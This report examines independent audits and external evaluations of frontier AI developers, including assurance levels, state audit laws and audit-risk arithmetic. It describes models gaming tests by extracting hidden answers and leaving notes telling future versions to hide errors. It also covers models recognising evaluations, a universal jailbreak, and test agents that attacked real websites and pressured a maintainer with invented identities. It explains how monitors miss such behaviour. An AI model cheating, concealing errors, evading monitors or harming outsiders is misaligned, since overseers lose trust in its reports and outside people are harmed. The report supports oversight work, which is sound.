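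The proposed audits also cover more risks than most safety frameworks do. Besides misuse of models and unintended model behaviour, they cover theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of different depths, which indicate how much a reader has to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the developer gives them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything significant.

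Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons.

METR's 2025 assurance checklist for Anthropic belongs near the lower end of this scale, because METR had to take most of the answers on trust. METR's team inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, since it can examine practices that aren't specific to one model. Neither arrangement would reliably expose a company that was trying to deceive METR.

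The levels describe an audit as of the day it ends, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. For example, a finding that a developer's monitoring is sufficient for agents with certain permissions would lapse once the developer gave the agents wider ones. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the rest and extra reviews after major changes.

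### Access under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals mainly with direct testing when it comes to outsiders' access. Companies that sign it are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not explain what this means in practice. Appropriate access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They propose an access level for each:

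| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | The state of the art | A model with a significant jump in capability |
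| AL3 | They see all the internal workings and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

If the levels have been matched to the Code correctly, a developer can sometimes comply with the Code at AL1. At that level, evaluators can find dangerous capabilities but can't be very confident that they have found them all. At higher levels they miss less, but the developer runs a greater risk of leaks. For instance, someone who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size.

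How long evaluators have access to a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have left them little time to design new tests or rerun any that went wrong.

These levels are only partly useful for a process review. Information about a model can include the developer's test results and details of its safeguards, which may help outsiders spot a threshold set in the wrong place. But an evaluator with AL3 access could retrain the model and still not learn how executives decided to release it. According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the Code did address the company itself, recommending that developers assess whether they would follow their frameworks.

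### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI safety. Only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

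Each of these developers must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment. The Act requires each developer to follow its own framework, but doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be.

In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance where needed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have been given enough authority. This assessment is the closest the required report comes to examining the quality of the developer's decisions. The auditor does not have to test any model or judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

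An ambitious auditor might go further and examine whether the evidence supports what the company has said about catastrophic risk. The part of the Act that the audit covers also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor could argue that checking compliance with this rule requires examining the evidence. A more cautious auditor could leave such questions to the state's attorney general.

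The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff. It protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list the auditor among these recipients. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, this looks like an omission worth fixing.

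The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. Legislators did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that helps its clients use a developer's products could audit that developer.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. State officials who ask for the report can also receive a redacted version. METR can comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions are justified, but the Act doesn't give auditors that right.

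A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit requirement, so bad publicity may worry developers more. The Act also doesn't require a developer to delay a release while it fixes a problem the auditor has found, although Homewood and colleagues suggest such a delay for problems in important areas.

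Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, instead of the state's own rules. One condition for designation is that the document requires equivalent independent audits. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 presumably would not qualify.

### California and New York

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors must be independent of the companies they assess, but the companies can pay them at market rates. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs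 McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

Earlier versions went further. One, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required a court hearing a claim over harm from a certified model to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but might also have protected those whose certifiers had been careless. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

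The June 2026 version had two sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The minimum standards concerned compliance with California law, and the advanced standards covered whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum and reflected emerging best practices. The advanced standards would have given auditors something closer to a test of adequacy, but neither set is in the final law. The law still requires the agency to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

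The other law regulates auditors' conduct. Starting in 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't evaluate systems they helped to build, and individual auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

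Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's competence. Auditors must describe their methods and list any certifications they hold, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the state declares that it isn't endorsing them. The law also requires an audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, along with material gaps in the evidence or access, which is one of its more useful rules. The report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it.

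AB 1405 may also affect voluntary reviews. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. An outside group that reviews a developer's controls for following its framework could therefore be conducting a "covered AI audit" and have to register, even though no law required the review.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to write safety plans and update them every year. Before the Illinois bill became law, the law firm Akerman noted that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow these plans.

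| Law | Who is covered | What an audit checks | Are models tested? | Who picks the auditor? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Compliance, including internal controls | Not required | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state designation | Risks from AI systems, by methods the auditor proposes | Depends on the method | A developer that wants an assessment | The state's criteria for auditors; no duty to publish findings |
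| California AB 1405 | Auditors checking compliance with state AI law | Compliance | Not required | Not specified | Auditors' registration details |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | The developer's safety plan |

### Are mandatory audits worth having?

A legal requirement applies even to companies that would never volunteer for an audit. A company could quietly withdraw from METR's four-company pilot, but a developer covered by the Illinois law has to publish an audit report every year. Required audits also benefit competitors. Some developers judge what risk is acceptable partly by what their rivals have released, and Homewood and colleagues argue that they might feel less pressure to rush if they could see those rivals following their own safety frameworks.

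Audits are most useful for promises that outsiders can't check. For example, an auditor with the right logs might have found the contractor conversations that bypassed Anthropic's bioweapon filters before the company disclosed them.

Box-ticking audits could reward the wrong behaviour. In Illinois, a developer can face a penalty for missing an ambitious target it set itself, while one with a vague target is safe. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The easiest way to pass every audit is therefore to promise less. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may want outside scrutiny, but their support would also make sense if they expected the audits to be undemanding.

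Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift towards requiring companies to show that their risk processes operate as intended. A process can operate as intended and still miss a serious danger, so an audit may make the public too confident if people take "independently audited" to mean "safe".

Legislators could instead require auditors to judge adequacy, but this would be much harder to enforce. METR and Anthropic disagreed in good faith about how much Anthropic's evidence showed, and a developer facing a penalty over such a disagreement would probably challenge the penalty in court. It is easier to prove whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. This is a reasonable argument for having the law require auditors to check compliance, as long as someone else examines adequacy.

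A shortage of auditors is probably a smaller obstacle in Illinois than for industry-wide audits, because few companies meet the computing and revenue thresholds. But each audit needs people who understand both frontier AI and auditing, and outside safety evaluators were scarce even before some started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Homewood and colleagues doubt that such a small market would attract the Big Four accounting firms.

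The law's competence requirement may not keep out weak auditors. A firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, which an accounting firm could perhaps meet by having hired one or two consultants. But more than a year remains before the first audits, and guaranteed demand should encourage firms to train people. Some of those calling for audits also stand to gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all seek the work.

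Even a narrow audit could give developers some reason to improve weak frameworks. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to identify every commitment that is too vague to check. An Illinois auditor could do this without deciding how much risk is acceptable. If the published report listed 20 such commitments, the developer would find it harder to present full compliance as an achievement, and the next auditor could check whether it had made any of them more specific.

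## Using a process review to decide what to test

Illinois will not require its auditors to test any model, and evaluators who do test models often have only days or weeks with one. A process review can help these evaluators use that time well by showing which of the developer's conclusions have the least support. To turn the review's findings into a test plan, an evaluator lists the key claims, rates the evidence for each, and identifies which would change the developer's conclusion if they were wrong. The claims to test first are those that have weak evidence and would have serious consequences if wrong.

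### From METR's ratings to a test plan

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 listed the key claims, which was difficult because Anthropic had not made clear how much each piece of evidence mattered. For example, Anthropic gave three reasons for believing that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR wanted to know which were more important. METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. An evaluator needs to know this before designing a test, because disproving a reason that the developer barely relied on would achieve little.

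Weaknesses in information and in reasoning call for different responses. METR found the information weaker on route 2, sabotage of particular safety projects, and route 4, poisoning later models' training data, because Anthropic had not explained how complex the necessary actions were. The obvious next step is to ask Anthropic to list those actions and the precautions against them. Its answer might settle the matter without an experiment.

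If the answer depends on a precaution working, the evaluator can test the precaution. For route 4, someone could add harmless marked records to a batch of training data and see whether the company's checks detect them. For route 2, the evaluator could have a model work on copies of several safety projects, with instructions to spoil some of them, and ask Anthropic's researchers to identify the spoiled ones. If the researchers missed most of them, Anthropic would need a better argument that this route adds little risk.

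Weak reasoning is harder to fix by asking the developer for more information. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. METR suggested testing whether the model can distinguish evaluations from real use, especially after training it to do so. A model that still fails after such training probably lacks the ability, while an untrained model might have the ability but not show it. METR also suggested testing Anthropic's monitors on incidents that people had identified, or on models with deliberately planted faults.

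None of METR's objections would have changed the overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the claim that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, for which METR had rated the evidence sufficient. An evaluator who tested only the claims with the worst ratings would not have tested this one. That would have been reasonable for Opus 4 but risky for its successors, because the claim could be false for a more capable model. A claim this important needs a new test for each new model, even if the last review found nothing wrong with it.

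Some tests aren't worth running even where the evidence is weak. For example, METR's transcripts didn't match what Anthropic's monitors were meant to detect, so a poor result on them would have been weak evidence against Anthropic's claim. OpenAI thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was meant to address. If evaluators write down the claim and the result that would count against it before testing, they are more likely to notice a mismatch before they spend a week on the test.

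### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is built around four safety claims from the start. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The pilot's claims come from *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026), which concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

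In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that for the first stage it will give Apollo Research selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and monitoring systems with the behaviour they flagged. Apollo can also run its own tests. In a separate post on assessing training runs, Apollo adds to this list the reward signals, the training environments, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The table sorts this material by the claim it bears on and gives one way the evidence for each claim could mislead.

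| Claim | Useful evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer | Training data, practice environments, rewards, checkpoints, responses to warning signs | A reward may favour subversion in a way nobody has noticed |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | The model may recognise the tests |
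| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | The monitors may have missed attempts |
| People or monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Samples of the model's reasoning, and tests of the monitors on known cases | The model may not write the reasoning down |

Some of the claims are harder to establish than others. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but no number of clean records can prove that the model never made one. Clean records are also weaker evidence when the monitors miss more attempts. If the monitors catch half of all attempts and the model has made one, there is a 50% chance that the records show nothing. The claim about internal use therefore depends heavily on the claim about detection, and an evaluator who found that detection was poor would have to discount both.

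Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detection. If it does the work in that order, it will reach the detection claim late, even though so much depends on it. But there are good reasons to start with training. Records of what OpenAI rewarded don't depend on how the model behaves when it thinks it is being watched, and there have already been warning signs. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users asked for as reinforcement learning went on.

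### How auditors decide how much to test

Apollo says that many of its principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Financial auditors have a simple model for deciding how much direct testing to do after they have examined a company's controls. They start from audit risk, the chance that they approve accounts containing a serious error, and break it into three parts:

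audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 200 describes audit risk as a function of these risks and lets auditors assess them in words instead of percentages. Textbooks usually teach audit risk as the product of the three.

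For an AI evaluator, inherent risk could be the chance that a model has a particular dangerous tendency, and control risk the chance that the developer's process has failed to find and fix it. A process review helps estimate the control risk. If the evaluator accepts an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets the inherent risk at 1, which assumes the model has the tendency, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 divided by the control risk.

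Suppose also that a model with this tendency misbehaves in 2% of trials. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent trials is 0.98^*n*, so the evaluator needs the smallest *n* that brings this down to the allowed detection risk:

| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the developer's process catches nothing) | 5% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 114 |
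| 0.2 | 25% | 69 |

A strong process saves the evaluator just over half of the trials, but only if the evaluator has judged the process correctly. If the evaluator puts the control risk at 0.2 when it is really 1, 69 clean trials leave an audit risk of 25%, five times the target. Nobody yet has a good way to choose a control risk figure for an AI developer. METR's "sufficient" rating, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

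The 5% is the chance that the danger exists and everyone misses it, which differs from the chance that a model is dangerous given that it passed. Suppose the inherent risk is 50%, the control risk is 100% and the detection risk is 10%, which gives an audit risk of 5%. Out of 100 such models, 50 are safe and pass, while 5 are dangerous and pass. A model that has passed therefore has a 5 in 55 chance of being dangerous, or about 9%.

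Auditors can do less testing when a company's controls are good, but they can't skip it entirely. ISA 330 requires some substantive testing, which means checking the figures themselves, for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the assessed risk. The standard gives two reasons: the auditor's risk assessment is a judgement and may miss something, and managers can override controls. Both reasons also apply to AI developers. An evaluator who followed this rule would run some tests on every key claim, even where the developer's process looked excellent.

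### Where the comparison breaks down

The figure of 149 assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write one scenario and then vary the wording, so 150 trials might consist of 15 scenarios with ten versions each. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a scenario, the evaluator has in effect run 15 trials. The chance of missing a tendency that shows up in 2% of scenarios is then 0.98^15, or 74%, although the report would still list 150 clean results. Adding scenarios reduces this chance much more than adding wordings does, but scenarios take longer to write.

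Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. Apollo Research (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among models that, according to their developers, speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, at random, and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate per trial falls from 2% to 0.4%, and 149 trials would miss the tendency 55% of the time. The evaluator would need 748 trials to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough. Evaluators can't easily measure the true rate of recognition, and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing it.

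A failure rate of 2% is also very high for some dangers. If an agent sabotaged one task in a thousand, a company running tens of thousands of agents would have a serious problem. An evaluator would need 2,995 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate, and few evaluators could write that many realistic scenarios. For behaviour this rare, they would probably do better to study training records or look for the conditions that make it more common.

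An auditor with the right invoice can recognise an error, but an AI evaluator may look at a dangerous action and not realise what it is. If graders spot only half of the failures they see, a 2% failure rate looks like 1%, and the evaluator needs 299 trials instead of 149 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure. Developers therefore make claims that their assessments would have caught a problem, known as reliability claims. Redwood Research argues in a post that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games, in which auditors look for a fault that researchers have planted in a model, strongly support such claims. Anthropic relied on a reliability claim when it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but it was only "moderately confident" in the claim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also relied on reliability claims.

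Multiplying the risks also assumes that the evaluator's chance of missing a danger is the same whether or not the developer has missed it. That may be roughly true if they use different methods. If the evaluator reruns the developer's tests or writes similar ones, it will probably miss the same dangers. In the worst case, the second check adds nothing and the detection risk is close to 1. This is a good reason to use the process review to choose the kind of test as well as the number of trials. If a developer has relied on simulated conversations, the evaluator may learn more from records of real internal use.

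### Searching for unlisted risks

When a process review finds serious weaknesses, the evaluator has reason to test the listed risks more thoroughly, but also to distrust the list. Running 149 trials instead of 69 does nothing about a danger the developer never thought of. The audit risk formula can't help with this, because someone has to name the error before the formula can be applied.

Auditors have a similar problem with transactions that a company has left out of its accounts. Checking entries in the ledger can't reveal a missing one, so auditors also start from other evidence, such as delivery records, and check that each sale appears in the ledger. An AI evaluator could start from incident reports, monitor alerts and staff complaints, and check whether each fits a danger on the developer's list. One alert that doesn't fit any listed danger may be noise, but 40 similar ones suggest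 that the list is incomplete.

The evaluator can do the same with systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mentions checking whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Computing bills show where models are running, so the evaluator could compare the bills with the list of monitored deployments.

Interviews with employees can also suggest what to test. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that such interviews "help you find your blind spots." An evaluator could ask staff what they would investigate with another month and which recent result surprised them. The answers will be more useful if the evaluator chooses whom to ask, because staff picked by the company may share its blind spots.

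Surprises are easier to spot when someone has written down what they expected. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly because this would reveal unexpected developments. An outsider could ask for those predictions and check which were furthest off. Suppose staff expected a model to solve 20% of a set of persuasion tasks and it solved 70%. The developer's list of dangers may then be inadequate, even if it was sensible for the weaker model staff expected.

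Evaluators can also search without a particular claim in mind. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is closer to this approach. METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the run, and revise its searches as it learns more. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the access it gives assessors lets them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." Apollo's claim-based plan will answer its four questions more clearly but could overlook a danger unrelated to subversion, which an open search is more likely to find. If an open search finds nothing, though, readers can't easily tell how much that means, because nobody knows what share of the possible dangers it covered.

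Reviewers can roughly estimate how many dangers remain unlisted with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, catch a second batch later, and count how many already have marks. Similarly, two teams of reviewers can list dangers separately and compare their lists. If one team lists 12, the other lists 10 and eight appear on both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. If only four appear on both lists, the estimate is 30 and the teams have found 18. The method requires the teams to work independently. People who have read the same safety papers tend to think of the same dangers, so the estimate will usually be too low. It can still show that a list is badly incomplete, but a large overlap is weak evidence that the list is complete.

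### Relying on internal auditors and reviewers

An outsider can save time by using checks the company's own staff have already made. Many large companies have an internal audit function, a team that reports directly to the board and examines how the organisation manages its risks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that such a team is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders will get. But in December 2025 they saw little evidence that anyone was providing this kind of assurance about AI developers' governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

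At most developers, an outsider will have to rely on internal reviewers. Reviewers like Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which criticised the draft report on Opus 4, know the systems well, but they are criticising their own employer's argument. Their objections are more convincing than their approval, because an employee has less to gain by raising a problem than by letting it pass. An evaluator can use each objection as an idea for a test, and check whether the company answered it or merely removed the passage it was about.

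In financial auditing, ISA 610 is the standard for deciding how far to rely on a company's own auditors. Outside auditors consider whether the internal team is competent, works systematically, and has a position in the company that supports its objectivity. They must do more of the work themselves where the risk is high or the question calls for a lot of judgement, and must repeat some of the internal work they use.

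At an AI developer, this approach would let an evaluator rely on a good internal team for factual matters, such as how many employees can use an unreleased model or whether staff reviewed each alert on time. The evaluator would repeat a random sample of the team's checks. If 59 repeated checks turn up no mistakes, an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, since at a 5% rate the chance of finding none would be just under 5% (0.95^59). The evaluator should decide independently whether an alignment assessment supports the company's conclusion, because that requires judgement about a serious risk.

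The choice of what to test also depends on how quickly internal audits go out of date. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three types, covering models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), and governance. They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly internal audit of a model will often concern one that the company has already replaced. An outsider could reasonably use a six-month-old internal audit of who has the authority to stop a release, after checking that the rules haven't changed.

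But governance audits also put the most pressure on internal auditors, who have to judge the executives running the company. Gomez and colleagues cite concern about whether auditors can stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Reporting to the board helps if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists, although the company would still choose and pay the specialists.

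An evaluator can ask for the last few internal audit reports and check what managers did about them. If the same weakness appears in three reports in a row, the auditors are probably doing their job but managers aren't fixing what they find. The evaluator could then rely on the auditors' findings but should still assess control risk as high, because finding a weakness reduces the risk only if somebody fixes it.

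## Broad review or targeted testing with limited effort

A process review helps an evaluator decide what to test, but it takes time away from testing. In a few weeks at a company, an evaluator can either examine many risks lightly or test the company's most capable system hard on a few. A light examination might mean reading the developer's evidence on a risk, asking staff about it, and running one or two quick tests.

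### The case for breadth and the case for depth

The best argument for a broad review is that some serious flaws are easy to find once somebody looks in the right place. METR found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey by reading the questions and asking how the company had counted the answers. A broad review also covers matters that aren't specific to one model, such as who reads the monitors' alerts, and a weakness there affects every model the company runs.

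The best argument for depth is that a light test can miss a serious danger and still leave people reassured. Some dangerous abilities show up only after evaluators have built the right tools or given the model a large budget of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it let the model use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a narrow hacking task and up to 100 million on each attempt at a simulated network. OpenAI reports that the model's performance was still improving at those limits, so a quick test with a small token budget would have made it look weaker.

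Testing a company's strongest model can also settle questions about its other models. If the strongest model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, the weaker ones probably can't either. This reasoning works for abilities, but a weaker model may have worse safeguards and far more users. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 publicly, so GPT-5.5's safeguards mattered more to the public. The strongest model may also be unknown to outsiders, as Anthropic's Model 2 was until August.

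| | Broad review | Targeted testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many risks, including company procedures | A few risks, often in one model |
| Reliability | Finds obvious flaws; a clean result is weak evidence | Finds subtler flaws; a clean result is stronger evidence if the test works |
| Speed | First findings within days | Often weeks, including time to build the test |
| Access | Documents, records and staff | The model, often with safeguards off |
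| Cost | Mostly experts' time | Experts' time, computing and secure facilities |
| Comparability | Good if every company answers the same questions | Good if every model takes the same test with the same budget |

Direct testing should, in principle, make developers easier to compare. Buck Shlegeris classifies tests of dangerous capabilities as easy to compare between developers, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as hard to compare. But deep tests take a lot of resources to repeat, so they are often run only a few times. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, a 32-step intrusion into a company network, in one of ten attempts. The best result by any model was three out of ten. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by chance.

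In-depth investigations can also be expensive. METR spent six days with Redwood investigating the Hugging Face attack, and estimated that the AI usage would have cost about $400,000 at public prices. OpenAI covered this usage. METR's list of updates reports that it secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but most academic groups could not pay for work on this scale.

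Developers have some reason to be careful about who gets deep access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Tests that gave no clear answer

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

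GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same tools, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
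| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three treatments of cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with programming ability it did not show. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

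METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, citing the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's evidence, even though it had run its own test. In July, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

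Tests for bad motives can be just as ambiguous. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a low score was to its advantage. It did not, and scored 99.6% on one such test. But in 52% of the samples from that test, the model gave moderate or stronger signs of knowing it was in an alignment test. It gave no such signs in the comparison samples, where it had no incentive to fail. The model may have scored well because it was honest or because it recognised the test.

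UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single method of getting around the model's safeguards that works on many different requests. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version before release.

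OpenAI said that outside testers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That may well be true, and OpenAI could also ban users who made suspicious requests. But UK AISI had tested the safeguards before OpenAI changed them, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the changes worked. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded that developers should not be the ones who decide whether such a model is safe to release.

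An evaluator can reduce this problem by reserving time for a retest. Six hours of attack is a small part of most testing schedules, so in this case there would probably have been time for a second attempt if OpenAI had fixed the configuration or delayed the release. Planning is harder for a model with strong safeguards. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the expert effort it needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

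### Outside tests that reached real systems

Testing the strongest models can also endanger people outside the test. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

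Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The two rates can't be compared fairly because the runs influenced one another. Some agents left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. An error in some of the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. These are failures of risk assessment, which outside evaluators look for at developers. UK AISI intends to have METR review the incident.

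Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reported a separate incident to OpenAI on 29 July. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The imaginary target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website (OpenAI, 2026).

UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular paused its evaluations too. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Since then, UK AISI has been adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

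These precautions take time to set up even for a short test, which favours a few long tests over many short ones. But when a plan has only a few tests, pausing one disrupts more of it. An evaluator who tests three areas in depth and has to stop one test on its second day loses a third of the plan.

### An invented example with 45 days

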